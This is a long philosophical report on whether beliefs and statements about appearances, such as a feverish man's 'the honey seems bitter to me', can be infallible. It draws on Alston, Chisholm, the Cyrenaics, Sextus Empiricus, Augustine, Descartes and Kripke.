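# Infallibility and certainty: whether statements limited to appearances can avoid error

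## What "infallible", "certain" and "seems" mean

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, an infallible belief is one that cannot be false if someone holds it. Philosophers have looked for such beliefs mainly among people's beliefs about how things appear to them, as distinct from how things are. In the *Meditations* of 1641, Descartes imagined a supremely cunning demon who deceives him about the whole external world. He held that even then it would be true that he seemed to see light, hear noise and feel heat. Many later writers made beliefs of this kind the foundation of all other knowledge, while others have argued that people make mistakes about their own experience much as they do about anything else. The question now has a technical side too, because language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce statements of uncertainty. Researchers test these for calibration,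 the match between stated confidence and the share of statements that turn out true.

A healthy woman tastes some honey and says "It is sweet." A man whose fever has upset his sense of taste tries the same honey and says "It is bitter." They contradict each other, and he is wrong. If he then says only "It seems bitter to me," he no longer contradicts her, and no test of the honey could refute him. But he also tells her much less, because she can't learn from his statement whether to use the honey in a cake.

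The retreat does not imply that "the honey is sweet" was ever doubtful. In *The Myth of the Given*, Chisholm (1964) complained that philosophers in the line of Descartes had misused "doubt", "certain" and "incorrigible" on this point. Someone who believes that a clock is on the mantelpiece can support that belief with another, such as that he saw it there this morning and nobody would have taken it. The belief therefore does not justify itself, but it does not follow that anybody doubts it or ought to. Chisholm did think that some statements about appearances justify themselves, and that this gives them a special place at the foundation of what people know. Whether they are also immune from error is a separate question, which depends on what "immune" means and what the speaker means by "seems".

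### Infallibility and its neighbours

In *Varieties of Privileged Access*, Alston (1971) collected passages in which philosophers from Descartes to Sydney Shoemaker credit people with a special authority about their own minds, and he found several quite different ideas in them.

Infallibility sounds like the strongest of these. A person's belief is infallible if, necessarily, they hold it only if it is true. For example, nobody can believe "I have at least one belief" without making it true. But an infallible belief may still be open to correction by other people. Suppose a schoolboy believes a theorem because he likes the look of it. His belief is infallible because a theorem cannot be false. A professor who has published a proof of the opposite, with a mistake nobody has found yet, would still have good grounds for correcting him.

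The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* defines a belief as incorrigible when no one else can have grounds for correcting it. Alston's definition is that no one else can *show* that the belief is mistaken. Since nobody can show that a truth is false, every infallible belief is incorrigible by his definition. The idea comes from A. J. Ayer, who allowed that a person describing what he now thinks or feels might be fallible, but held that "his word is sovereign". Suppose an optician asks a patient which of two lenses makes the letters look sharper, and the patient picks the left one but still wonders whether he is right. If Ayer is correct, nobody else can overrule the patient, though he can doubt himself.

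In the psychological sense, an indubitable belief is one that the believer cannot doubt. That does not make the belief true, and the inability to doubt it may not be to the believer's credit. Alston mentions small children who cannot imagine that their parents are mistaken, and religious fanatics who cannot question the tenets of their sect. He therefore used "indubitable" to mean that there cannot be any *grounds* for doubt. On his definitions, infallibility is the strongest property, indubitability is weaker, and incorrigibility is the weakest. This ordering fails if "indubitable" is used in the psychological sense, because a person may be unable to doubt something that everyone around him can see is false.

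All of these properties belong to beliefs, but self-intimation belongs to the states that the beliefs are about. A state is self-intimating if one cannot be in it without believing that one is in it. David Hume claimed something like this when he wrote that the sensations of the mind must "appear in every particular what they are". Alston called it omniscience because it rules out ignorance, whereas infallibility rules out error. Luminosity, a related and weaker notion, requires only that a person in the state be in a position to know it. One of Alston's cases helps show that a belief about a state can be indubitable even if the state is not self-intimating. A mother keeps her daughter away from society because she fears a rival, but she sincerely denies having this motive. If she is also incapable of doubting her denial, her belief about her motives is indubitable, but the motive is not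 self-intimating, because she has it and believes that she does not.

Self-intimation also does not make the matching beliefs reliable. An anxious man might believe he is in pain whenever he is, but also sometimes when he is only frightened. His pain would then be self-intimating, but his belief that he is in pain would still be a poor guide to whether he is.

His belief lacks epistemic certainty, the highest standing that grounds can give a belief. Some philosophers have claimed this standing for beliefs they did not consider infallible. A. C. Ewing, whom Alston quotes, could not help being absolutely certain that he felt warm, and thought that he ought to be certain. Yet he saw no self-contradiction in supposing that he might make mistakes in introspection, meaning whatever process people use to form beliefs about their own present mental states.

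Philosophers use these terms inconsistently, "incorrigible" most of all. Norman Malcolm and Shoemaker used it for what this report calls infallibility, and Thomas Nagel used it for self-intimation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) uses it for a belief that its holder is incapable of giving up. Two philosophers who disagree over whether reports of pain are "incorrigible" may just mean different things by the word.

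### Why a guaranteed truth can still be a guess

People use "certain" for both a feeling and an epistemic standing. Someone is psychologically certain of something when he is supremely convinced of it. He may be psychologically certain that it is raining in Paris with no reason to think so. A person may also have the best possible grounds for a belief, fail to notice how good they are, and waver. Descartes also spoke of moral certainty, which is enough for the conduct of ordinary life and, on one version of his text, is compatible with being wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* adds objective certainty, which a proposition has when it is necessarily true, whatever anyone thinks of it. Only epistemic certainty bears directly on the man with the honey, because the question is how good his epistemic position is.

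It is tempting to define epistemic certainty as infallibility. A belief that cannot be false would seem to leave nothing to wish for. The definition fails, and necessary truths are what break it. Written out, with the box standing for "necessarily", the condition is

□(S believes p → p)

If p is necessary, meaning that it could not have been false under any circumstances, then the conditional inside the brackets also holds under all circumstances, whoever S is and whatever led S to believe p. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is necessarily true if it is true at all. A pupil who knows no number theory might toss a coin, heads for true and tails for false, and believe the conjecture because the coin landed heads. If the conjecture is true, her belief could not have been false, so she is infallible about it in the strict sense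 even though she is guessing. Many philosophers also hold that water could not have been anything other than H2O. If they are right, a person who believes that water is H2O because of a source he has no reason to trust is infallible about it in the same sense.

The guess also casts doubt on a step in Alston's argument. He reasoned that nobody could have a stronger justification for a belief than the logical impossibility of its being mistaken, and he defined infallibility so that whoever believes a proposition of the relevant type thereby knows it. Yet the pupil does not know, even though she cannot be mistaken. Alston was discussing beliefs about a person's own current mental states, which are contingent, since the honey might not have seemed bitter to the man. These beliefs are not guaranteed to be true in the way that beliefs in necessary truths are, but a person can still hold a belief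 that is guaranteed to be true without having good grounds for it. A man who believed that he had at least one belief because he read it in his horoscope would be infallible on that point, but his reason for believing it would be poor.

One repair philosophers have tried is to require that the believer's grounds guarantee the truth of the belief. If "guarantee" means logically entail, this fails, because any ground, even "the coin fell heads", entails every necessary truth. Another repair is to say that S is certain of p when the probability of p given S's justification, j, is 1. If probability here reflects how often a way of forming beliefs has yielded truths, the coin toss scores about one half, and the pupil is correctly classed as not certain. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, j can give p a probability of 1 only if j already has that probability itself. The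 certainty of p then depends on the certainty of j, which depends on something further, and the regress stops only if some beliefs have a probability of 1 without support from others. It is hard to see what could give them that probability. Beliefs about appearances are among the few candidates proposed, which is one reason philosophers have put so much effort into defending them.

On a third approach, a belief is certain if it comes from a ground or method that could not have produced a false belief on any occasion. Tossing a coin and reading horoscopes both fail this test. This seems the most promising of the repairs for present purposes, because it raises the right question about the man with the honey, which is whether what led him to believe that the honey seems bitter could also have led him to believe it when the honey did not seem bitter.

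Some philosophers define certainty by rank, without requiring any guarantee. Chisholm at first counted a proposition as certain for a person if accepting it is more reasonable than suspending judgement on it and no other proposition is more reasonable for that person to accept. By this definition, someone with only weak evidence about everything would be certain of whatever he had the least weak evidence for. Chisholm's later definition therefore added that believing the proposition must be more justified than suspending judgement on *any* proposition. This is a very demanding requirement. Nobody has any reason to think that the number of people now alive is even, or that it is odd, so suspending judgement on that is about as justified as anything could be. It is not clear that believing even "I exist" is more justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no account of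 certainty so far is fully satisfactory. "The highest standing a belief can have by way of grounds" is therefore only a rough description of what an account would have to capture.

Whether beliefs about one's own experience count as certain depends heavily on the account of certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the thought "It hurts" in someone who has just dropped a hammer on his foot. It argues that if certainty requires strict infallibility, the thought is not certain, because it is contingent and believing it does not make it true. If certainty requires an accessible ground that entails the truth of the belief, the thought may well be certain, since the pain is itself the ground and the sufferer has access to it. The first argument is incomplete. Someone who thinks such beliefs infallible can agree that believing in a pain does not create it, but may hold that a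 person could not have had that very belief without the pain. Whether that is so is a substantial question that the definition of infallibility leaves open.

### The belief, the sentence and the utterance

So far, "infallible" has described beliefs. Philosophers have often applied it to statements or reports instead, which invites confusion. Shoemaker held that if a person *sincerely asserts* a statement about his own pain or mental images, it makes no sense to suppose him mistaken. But a sincere speaker can misspeak. Suppose the feverish man believes that the honey seems bitter to him and, meaning to report this, says "It seems better to me." His statement is false, because the honey does not seem better to him, but his belief has not changed.

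A wrong word can also come from a wrong idea of the language. A learner of English who thinks that "bitter" means what "sour" means will sincerely describe a sour taste as bitter, without any slip of the tongue. The English sentence is again false, but the learner need not be mistaken about the taste. A speaker may also lie. C. I. Lewis, in a passage that Alston quotes, held that apprehensions of what experience presents are not subject to any possible error, but allowed that one could tell a lie about it. These claims are consistent because a lie is a fault in the utterance, the particular act of producing the words, and not in the belief.

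These cases show that someone can utter a false sentence about how things seem to him. They leave open the more interesting claim that nobody can have a false *belief* about it. But it is less clear what someone believes than what he says, especially when he has put nothing into words. Alston gives a workable test. A person believes that p, in the broad sense Alston needs, if he would tend to assert p when asked, provided that he understood the question and was disposed to be sincere. By that test, the man believes that the honey seems bitter even while he is silently reaching for a glass of water. The test also shows why critics may suspect that defenders of infallibility can explain away any false report by blaming the words. That defence requires some independent reason to think that the speaker misspoke or misunderstood, as there is with the learner of English.

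### What "seems" can mean

In *Perceiving* (1957), Chisholm distinguished several uses of what he called "appear words", such as "seems", "appears" and "looks". Brogaard (2014) gives a careful account of these uses in *The Phenomenal Use of 'Look' and Perceptual Representation*. The distinction matters here because a sentence may be quite safe from error on one use and easy to refute on another.

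When "seems" is used epistemically, saying that something seems so implies that the speaker believes it or is inclined to. For example, someone who hears a flood warning on the radio might say, "It looks like we ought to evacuate." Brogaard suggests reading such remarks as claims about what is probable given the speaker's evidence. Her test for epistemic looks is that they go away when a reasonable person learns something that undercuts them. If the radio station announces that the warning was a hoax, it no longer looks as though anyone ought to leave.

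Other appearances persist even when people know they are misleading. In Chisholm's example, a patient tells his eye doctor that the letters on the chart now appear to run together, though neither of them believes that they do. The two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equal in length but have arrowheads pointing opposite ways, and they still look unequal to people who have measured them.

Among these cases, Chisholm distinguished a comparative use. In this use, a thing appears white if it appears the way white things appear under certain conditions, and the context determines which conditions. "It looks like a pig" may mean that it looks the way one would normally expect pigs to look. Grammar does not reliably show whether a use is comparative. In an example of Brogaard's, an athlete "looks unwell but ready to go". This may mean that his pallor makes him look like a sick person and his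 uniform makes him look like a player, although the sentence contains no word of comparison.

The remaining use of "seems" describes how the thing is present in experience, without comparing it to anything or expressing an inclination to believe. The philosopher Frank Jackson named this the phenomenal use and, according to Gu (2022) in *Propositional Intentionalism and the Argument from Appearance*, tied it to words for colour, shape and distance. "It looks blue to me" is therefore an example, but "it looks like a cow" is not. "Sweet" and "bitter" would presumably be the corresponding words for taste. A phenomenal belief is a belief about what one's own present experience is like, which a speaker would express with this use of "seems".

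Not everyone accepts that English has a phenomenal use of "looks". Michael Thau argued against it from the sentence "It looks red and very old." "Looks" occurs only once there, so it ought to have a single meaning, but "old" is not a word for a colour, a shape or a distance. Alex Byrne agreed with Thau about Jackson's narrow version of the phenomenal use but defended a broader one, which he found in Chisholm. On this version, an animal can "look centaurian" by presenting a characteristic overall shape, colouring and gait, without being compared to any centaur. Mike Martin held that "the stick looks bent", said of a stick half in water, means that the stick strikes the speaker the way bent things normally do. Brogaard replies that such comparisons presuppose what they are meant to replace. To say that the stick looks the way bent sticks look is to say that there is some way that bent sticks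 look, and that this stick looks *that* way, and "looks" in the second half is not comparative. I see no easy answer to her reply in the grammar alone.

In any case, the dispute is about English usage. A person can attend to the taste in his mouth and form a belief about it whether or not his language has a special verb for this.

Urmson (1952), in *Parenthetical verbs*, drew attention to verbs such as "believe", "suppose" and "guess", which a speaker can put in the middle or at the end of a sentence. They help the hearer to assess the claim but are not part of it. "It seems" often works in the same way. Someone who says "The honey, it seems, is bitter" is talking about the honey, and weakens his claim in case he is wrong. According to Freitag, Wittgenstein similarly took "I believe that p" to be a "hesitant assertion" of p and denied that it reports on any person at all. Nes, in *Assertion,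 Belief, and ‘I believe’-Guarded Affirmation*, gives an everyday example: a passer-by, asked the way to the station, answers that he believes it is down the first street on the left. His answer is about the station, which is what the traveller asked about.

Such a phrase is a hedge. An appearance report is meant to describe how things seem to the speaker now. The same words can serve for either, and the quickest way to tell them apart is to contradict the speaker. If someone tells the feverish man that the honey is sweet, he should withdraw his statement if he was hedging. If he was reporting an appearance, he can agree and add that the honey still seems bitter to him. The report is limited to the present because by tomorrow he will be relying on memory. William James observed that even those who thought the immediate awareness of a conscious state was beyond error had to admit that memory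 can fail a moment later.

Suppose the man knows that he has a fever and that the honey is sweet, and he says, "The honey seems bitter to me." Whether his sentence is true depends on how he is using "seems."

| Use of "seems" | What he means | What would make it false | In his case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | I am inclined to believe that the honey is bitter | He has no such inclination | False |
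| Comparative | It tastes to me the way bitter things taste to healthy people | It tastes to him some other way, for instance as sour things do | True, if the fever produces that taste |
| Phenomenal | My present experience of it is of a bitter taste | His experience is not of that kind | True |
| Hedge | The honey is bitter, though I do not vouch for it | The honey is not bitter | False |

If "seems" is a hedge, the sentence can be wrong in any way that people are wrong about honey, and the word protects the speaker's reputation more than it protects his statement from being false. On the epistemic use, he can be wrong about his own inclinations, as Alston's mother was about her motives. If Brogaard is right that this use concerns evidence, he can also misjudge what his evidence supports. On the comparative use, he has to remember how bitter things taste to healthy people, and he may confuse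 bitterness with sourness.

Even the phenomenal use of "seems" involves more than experience if the sentence keeps an object, such as honey, as its subject. Gu attributes to Chisholm the view that appearance words ascribe appearances to ordinary objects. If so, "the honey seems bitter to me" is about the honey, and it runs into difficulty when the jar turns out to contain syrup. A cautious speaker would describe only the taste. He would then make no claim about the outside world or his evidence and no comparison with other people, but he would still be applying the word "bitter", or the thought behind it, to something he did not make up. This leaves open on which of these uses, if any, error is impossible.

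## Knowing an appearance and merely voicing it

A speaker can avoid saying anything false either by making a claim that could not be false or by making no claim at all. If the feverish man says "The honey seems bitter to me", and nobody could be mistaken in believing this of himself, his claim is safe from error. If he only groans, he has said nothing false, because a groan is neither true nor false. These two kinds of safety are easy to confuse because his hostess may learn much the same from the sentence as from the groan. The Cyrenaics, a Greek school of philosophers, claimed infallible knowledge of their own experience. Sextus Empiricus, whose works are the best surviving account of Pyrrhonian scepticism, reported how things appeared to him without claiming to know anything.

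### The Cyrenaics on being sweetened

The Cyrenaics took their name from Cyrene in North Africa, the home of Aristippus, a companion of Socrates. None of their writings on knowledge survives, so their views are known only through later authors, several of them hostile, whose reports Tsouna translates in *Sources and Testimonies*. The Cyrenaics held that a person can apprehend only his own *pathē*, or affections, which are the states he undergoes when something warms him, hurts him or tastes sweet to him. "Apprehend" translates a Greek verb meaning to grasp something securely with the mind. According to Sextus, the Cyrenaics thought people can speak infallibly, truly and irrefutably about their affections, but not about whatever causes them.

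The Cyrenaics' argument against claims about causes started from illness. Ancient writers supposed that people with jaundice see everything as yellow, even things that everyone else considers white. Something that is not yellow can therefore affect a person as yellow things do, so he cannot infer from how he is affected that the thing is yellow. Warren, in *Plutarch's Adversus Colotem and the Cyrenaics*, points out that this argument needs only the possibility of error. Showing that such errors are usual would even have hurt the Cyrenaics' case. If sweet tastes mostly came from things that are not sweet, a sweet taste would be a fairly good sign that something was not sweet, and people could learn about honey from its taste. The argument works only for someone who refuses to say anything about an object until his grounds exclude error.

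The illnesses do not support the other half of the doctrine, that nobody errs about his own affections. Warren connects this claim with the absence of conflict. If honey tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another, they disagree if each makes a claim about the honey, but neither has reason to dispute the other's report of his own affection. Plutarch compared the Cyrenaics to people under siege who have abandoned the country outside and shut themselves in. But the absence of conflict shows at most that a belief is incorrigible. The only survivor of a shipwreck has nobody to contradict him about the date, and he may still have it wrong. The Cyrenaics needed something more to show that such beliefs are infallible. According to Plutarch, they said that each affection contains its own evidence, which nothing can reverse, but this restates the claim more than it argues for it.

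The Cyrenaics used odd vocabulary because they wanted to leave out everything doubtful. A Cyrenaic eating honey would say "I am sweetened" rather than "I am tasting something sweet," which mentions a thing with a taste. According to O'Keefe (2011), in *The Cyrenaics vs. the Pyrrhonists on Knowledge of Appearances*, he would avoid even "It seems to me that I am tasting something sweet." Likewise, a man with jaundice is "moved yellowly," where the adverb describes how he is affected without mentioning a yellow thing. O'Keefe compares this with "I am appeared to redly," a phrase Chisholm coined for a similar reason.

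Colotes, a follower of Epicurus in the third century BC, joked that the Cyrenaics must call themselves "walled" or "horsed" when they meet a wall or a horse. Plutarch thought this malicious, since the Cyrenaics' own examples were of sweetness, cold, light and the like. But the joke also made a serious complaint, that someone with no opinion about where the wall is ought to walk into it. Warren answers that the Cyrenaics probably accepted that there was a wall in front of them and declined only to say what it was really like. O'Keefe disagrees, arguing in *The sources and scope of Cyrenaic skepticism* (2015) that a Cyrenaic who burns his hand will not even say that the thing burning him is a fire. On that reading, Colotes's complaint is harder to answer.

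O'Keefe and Warren agree that the Cyrenaics assumed that their affections had external causes of some kind. This makes "I am sweetened" less safe than it looks, because the passive verb suggests that something does the sweetening. Suppose a man who has eaten nothing has a sweet taste in his mouth because of a nerve disorder. If "I am sweetened" implies an external cause, his statement is false. To be safe from error, he must mean only that he has the taste.

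Aristocles of Messene, an Aristotelian of the second century AD, objected to the Cyrenaics that "I am being burnt" is an expression and not an affection. Anyone who says it must know that he himself is being burnt and not his neighbour, and that it is happening now and not last year. He must also be able to tell pain from pleasure. The objection is a good one. A person's belief that he is being burnt can be true or false, unlike the burn itself, because in forming the belief he attributes the burn to himself and classifies it. The Cyrenaics need to explain why he could never do this wrongly.

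### Sextus on honey that appears sweet

Sextus was a physician and Pyrrhonian sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD. A Pyrrhonian sceptic suspends judgement because, for any argument, he can find an equally convincing one on the other side. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus still grants that honey appears sweet to him and asks only whether it is as it appears. But he also says that the sceptic apprehends nothing, while the Cyrenaics said that they apprehended their affections. O'Keefe asks whether this difference is real, and he first makes the case that it is only verbal.

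Sextus lists several differences between the Cyrenaics and the sceptics. The Cyrenaics aim at pleasure and the sceptics at tranquillity. The Cyrenaics also declare that nobody can know the nature of external things, whereas the sceptics suspend judgement about it. He does not say that the Cyrenaics claim to know their own affections and the sceptics do not, which is a strange omission if he thought this difference mattered. He also treats appearances much as the Cyrenaics treat affections. He thinks that nobody disputes whether a thing appears this way or that, and that a sceptic who feels cold would not say "I think I am not cold." Sextus explains that when the sceptic says he apprehends nothing, he means only that he apprehends none of the unclear matters that philosophers investigate. He can still apprehend what is clear, such as how honey appears. Many scholars believe that Greek philosophers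 used words like "true" and "knowledge" only for the world outside the mind. If so, Sextus and the Cyrenaics may have differed about appearances only in whether to say that we "know" them.

O'Keefe thinks that the two schools are nevertheless doing different things. When Sextus reports how honey appears, he is usually talking about the honey. R. J. Hankinson, whom O'Keefe quotes, compares this to complimenting someone on her appearance, which belongs to her and isn't something in the mind of the person complimenting her. Sextus will also fill in "x seems F" with almost anything. The wind can seem warm to him, cannibalism can seem impious because of the customs of his society, and arguments can seem powerful. He describes his whole book as a record of how things appear to him. The Cyrenaics kept to raw feels, such as being chilled or reddened. They had no verb for being struck by an argument,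 and inventing one would have produced a word as odd as Colotes's "horsed".

O'Keefe's more important point is that appearance reports are beyond dispute for different reasons in the Cyrenaics and in Sextus. The Cyrenaics had a theory that an affection is self-evident to the person who has it, once its description leaves out all reference to external things. A sincere statement of it is therefore infallible. Sextus has no theory of experience and does not want one. On O'Keefe's reading, his report that he feels chilly is indubitable only in the psychological sense, because he cannot deny it, just as he cannot help shivering. O'Keefe imagines a philosopher insisting that the sceptic must at least know how a table seems to him. The sceptic replies that the table does seem red, that he has no opinion on the further question, and that he would be happy to discuss any theory the philosopher proposes.

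The contrast in vocabulary is less sharp than O'Keefe makes it. In the translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Sextus Empiricus*, Sextus concedes that honey appears to sweeten "inasmuch as we are sweetened in a perceptual way", which sounds very like something a Cyrenaic would say. The argument about theory is stronger because it does not depend on a single word. But it rests partly on what Sextus *should* say to be a consistent sceptic, and he may never have asked whether he knew how things appeared to him. Keeling (2019), in *Pathos in the Theaetetus*, reads him this way, as accepting his experience and seeing no use in inquiring into its nature or whether it counts as knowledge.

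Arguments are a problem for the view that the sceptic makes no claim at all. We can fairly easily imagine honey striking someone as sweet while he takes no view about the honey, but it is much harder to imagine an argument striking him as sound while he has no inclination to accept its conclusion. Myles Burnyeat, who did not think that the sceptic has beliefs about appearances, saw this problem and wrote that in philosophical cases the impression simply *is* assent to the conclusion as true.

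Barney (1992), in *Appearances and Impressions*, goes further and suspects that everyday talk of appearances always expresses a judgement, even if only a preliminary one. She finds this view in Plato's *Sophist*, where an appearance is a mixture of perception and judgement. It also fits Cicero's story about Anaxagoras, who was sure that water is black and that snow is solidified water, and who said that snow did not even appear white to him. Barney argues that Anaxagoras's theory could hardly have changed what his senses delivered before he made any judgement. Anaxagoras may have been exaggerating. But if Barney is right, a sceptic who says that honey seems sweet has made a judgement about honey, and he can still be wrong about it even though he has marked it as open to correction.

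### Whether Greek philosophers counted appearances as true

Burnyeat had a general reason for denying that Sextus claims to know how things appear. In two papers of 1980 and 1982, he argued that "true" in these ancient discussions always meant true of the real, objective world. Calling honey's sweet appearance true would therefore mean that the honey is sweet, and a statement that only records the appearance would be neither true nor false. Since believing something means accepting it as true, a sceptic could not believe such a statement, let alone know it. Burnyeat credited Descartes with making a person's own experience something that can be described truly, like anything else, though he allowed that Augustine had already recognised knowledge of it.

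In *Subjectivity, Ancient and Modern*, Fine (2003) takes up Burnyeat's claims and compares the Cyrenaics, Sextus and Descartes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), she thinks that a sceptic who says honey seems sweet to him believes it is true that it seems sweet, but does not believe that it is sweet.

The Cyrenaics are awkward for Burnyeat because, in Sextus's account of their doctrine, it is *true* that the man with jaundice is yellowed, although people consider it false that the thing in front of him is yellow. Even if Sextus, writing centuries after the first Cyrenaics, put their doctrine into later terms, this use of "true" would still date from his own time at the latest, some fourteen hundred years before Descartes. The passage does not settle what Sextus believed about his own appearances, because he could have understood this usage without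 adopting it. O'Keefe thinks Fine has shown that Sextus's words *allow* appearances to be true and known, but not that they commit him to saying so.

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates remarks that it is hard to show that anyone's present experience is untrue. Keeling argues that Socrates is discussing a theory associated with Protagoras, in which appearances count as knowledge because they match the external world. On this reading, the remark does not claim infallible knowledge of one's own mind, so it is not an earlier counterexample to Burnyeat.

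Michael Frede read Sextus differently. He held that a sceptic who assents to an appearance accepts its content. Such a sceptic believes, in the ordinary way, that honey is sweet, and refuses only to believe it because of philosophical or scientific arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends this reading by appeal to Stoic usage, which Sextus borrows. In that usage, a person who assents to an impression of an apple judges that there is an apple. If Frede is right, Sextus does not limit himself to appearances, and he can be mistaken about honey like anyone else.

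Part of the dispute may be about the word "belief". Gisela Striker observed that if appearances guide what the sceptic does, he has beliefs in at least a weak sense. Alston's test, based on what a person would sincerely assert if questioned, also seems to favour Fine, since the sceptic readily answers that the honey seems sweet. But this answer passes the test only if it is an assertion, which Jonathan Barnes denied. He compared the sceptic's saying "The tower seems round" to saying "ouch!". In his view, the sceptic expresses what he is experiencing but states nothing, not even that he is experiencing it.

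### Cries, avowals and conditionals

Wittgenstein had made a similar suggestion in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him first exclamations and later sentences. "I am in pain" then takes the place of the cry and does not describe it. Wittgenstein offered this as one possible account of how words come to refer to sensations. Some philosophers have developed it into a theory on which avowals, utterances in which people voice their present states of mind, are not true or false at all. The theory is attractive because it would be absurd to ask someone who says he is in pain how he found out, just as it would be if he had groaned. Wittgenstein himself thought that nobody could say of him, except perhaps as a joke, that he *knew* he was in pain.

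The theory has difficulty explaining longer sentences that contain "I am in pain." Suppose a walker with a bad knee says, "If I am in pain, I shall rest." He need not be in pain when he says this, and he is not crying out, so the words "I am in pain" must contribute something else to the meaning of his sentence. Later his knee starts to hurt, and he says "I am in pain" and concludes that he will rest. His inference is valid only if the words mean the same thing both times, and they cannot if the second utterance is just a substitute for a cry. Peter Geach raised this objection in the 1960s against a range of theories that explained what sentences mean by what speakers do in uttering them.

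The feverish man needs such inferences too. He may reason that if the honey seems bitter to him, he still has a fever, and that since it does seem bitter, he still has one. His doctor might reach the same conclusion from seeing him grimace, but the man could not use his own grimace as a premise. Barnes's sceptic may not mind losing such inferences, because he doesn't put forward arguments as his own, but most other speakers would find the loss serious.

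Dorit Bar-On, in *Speaking My Mind* (2004), replied by distinguishing the act of speaking from the sentence spoken. When the walker says "I am in pain," his act can express his pain as directly as a groan would, without his first examining himself and reaching a verdict. But the sentence still means that he is in pain, and is true or false depending on whether he is. It has the same meaning in the conditional, where he is not expressing any pain. Someone who greets a friend with "I'm so happy to see you" may likewise be both voicing her happiness and telling the truth about it.

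An avowal that can be true can presumably also be false, and Bar-On accepts this. Suppose a patient is so afraid of an injection that he says "That hurts!" when the nurse has only touched his arm with cold cotton wool. If he felt cold but no pain, he used words that express pain when he had none, and what he said is false. Bar-On's account helps explain why people do not usually challenge avowals, but it does not make avowals infallible. It does allow that the patient can know he is in pain when he is, whereas a cry is not knowledge.

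Someone who wants his statement to be as safe from error as a groan must therefore give up knowledge of how the honey seems. He can be neither wrong nor right about it, and he cannot use it as a basis for other knowledge, which is what Descartes and Chisholm hoped to do. This is not a problem for Sextus, who was not trying to build knowledge on appearances. The Cyrenaics do claim knowledge, so they have to show that nobody could believe he is being sweetened when he is not.

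## Arguments that beliefs about appearances cannot be false

According to Plutarch, the Cyrenaics said that each affection carries its own evidence, and no surviving text gives them a better argument. The Christian philosopher Augustine had a much better one, at least for some beliefs. He was answering the Academics, sceptics of Plato's school who held that people cannot know anything. They argued that for any true impression there could be a false one that seemed exactly the same.

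### Surviving deception

In *The City of God*, in a passage reprinted in *Augustine on the Certainty of Self-Knowledge*, Augustine imagines the Academics suggesting that he may be deceived even about his own existence. He replies, "if I am deceived, I am." In steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who is mistaken about something exists.
2. Suppose that Augustine is mistaken in believing that he exists.
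3. Then he exists.
4. So his belief is true, and he is not mistaken after all.
5. The supposition contradicts itself, so he cannot be mistaken in believing that he exists.

This argument works. Step 1 is only the claim that a mistake requires someone to make it. The argument also doesn't rely on his existence being a necessary truth, which it isn't, since he might never have been born. His belief is therefore infallible in a more interesting way than the coin-tossing pupil's belief in Goldbach's conjecture, because holding it guarantees that it is true.

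In *On the Trinity*, Augustine says "I know I am alive" rather than "I know I am awake," because someone asleep or mad may be wrong about nearly everything he sees but is still alive. Augustine admits that such certainties would be very few if they did not multiply. He therefore adds that he knows that he knows he is alive, and so on without end, though he learns nothing about objects such as honey this way.

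Augustine's next, more ambitious example is a man who says that he wants not to be mistaken. Augustine thinks it would be impudent to tell him "Perhaps you are deceived," because whatever else he is wrong about, he still wants not to be wrong. Mistakes about other things do leave this want untouched, but Augustine gives no argument that the man cannot be mistaken about the want itself. Someone who is mistaken about what they want, as Alston's jealous mother was, must exist, but need not want what they think they want.

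In the third book of *Against the Academicians*, Augustine says he does not see how an Academic could refute someone who says he knows that a thing appears white or tastes sweet to him. If a sceptic asks whether wild olive leaves, which goats love, are bitter in themselves, Augustine answers that they are bitter to him, whatever they may be to the goat. He advises people to assent only to the fact that a thing appears a certain way to them, and promises that they will then not be deceived.

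Suppose, then, that a man mistakenly believes that a wall appears white to him. It follows that he exists and has a belief, but not that the wall appears white to him, so the supposition does not contradict itself as it did before. To reach a contradiction, we would have to add that nobody can believe that something appears white to him unless it does, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

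Limiting his claims to appearances protects Augustine from the Academics' examples of error. They appealed to oars that look bent in water, to dreams and to madness, where things are not as they appear. But a thing must appear somehow in order to differ from how it appears, so the Academics would need some other kind of mistake to show that he is wrong about the appearance itself. *St. Augustine Against the academicians* (1951) finds the dispute partly verbal, because the Academics would have called many things "appearances" that Augustine called "truths". People might still be wrong about appearances in some way that the Academics had not described.

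In the Second Meditation, Descartes claims that even someone deceived by the demon truly seems to see light and feel heat. He goes further than Augustine by adding that sensing, in the restricted sense of seeming to see or feel, is simply thinking. How much this premise helps the argument depends on what "thinking" means.

If seeming to see a light is just *thinking that* one sees a light, then the demon's victim must seem to see one, because the demon could not deceive him about the light without making him think it was there. But this is the epistemic use of "seems", which describes what he is inclined to believe, not what his experience is like. Someone at a séance who has been promised a faint glow may think he sees it while his visual experience stays as dark as before. If "thinking" instead includes every kind of conscious experience, as it usually does in Descartes, then seeming to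 see a light is an experience, and we need a separate reason to suppose that nobody can misjudge it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that in the Third Meditation Descartes explains his certainty that he is a thinking thing by his clear and distinct perception of it. He could explain his certainty that he seems to see in the same way. That certainty would then depend on the reliability of clear and distinct perception, which needs its own defence, rather than on the fact that a deceived person must exist.

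### Whether what feels like pain must be pain

Another argument starts from the nature of feelings. Iron pyrites can look like gold without being gold, and a person can have a sensation of heat when nothing near him is hot. Saul Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, that pain is different, because a sensation that feels like pain *is* pain. He used this point against philosophers who identified pains with states of the brain, but it also suggests an argument for infallibility:

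1. A person can be wrong about something only if how it seems to him can differ from how it is.
2. Whatever feels like pain is pain.
3. So with pain, how it seems cannot differ from how it is.
4. So nobody can be wrong in believing that he is in pain.

But "feels like pain to him" can mean either that he *has* a painful feeling or that he *judges* himself to be in pain. On the first reading, step 2 is true but almost trivial, because it means only that whoever has a painful feeling has a painful feeling, which is not a claim about anyone's beliefs. On the second, the conclusion does follow, but only because step 2 is now the same claim as the conclusion.

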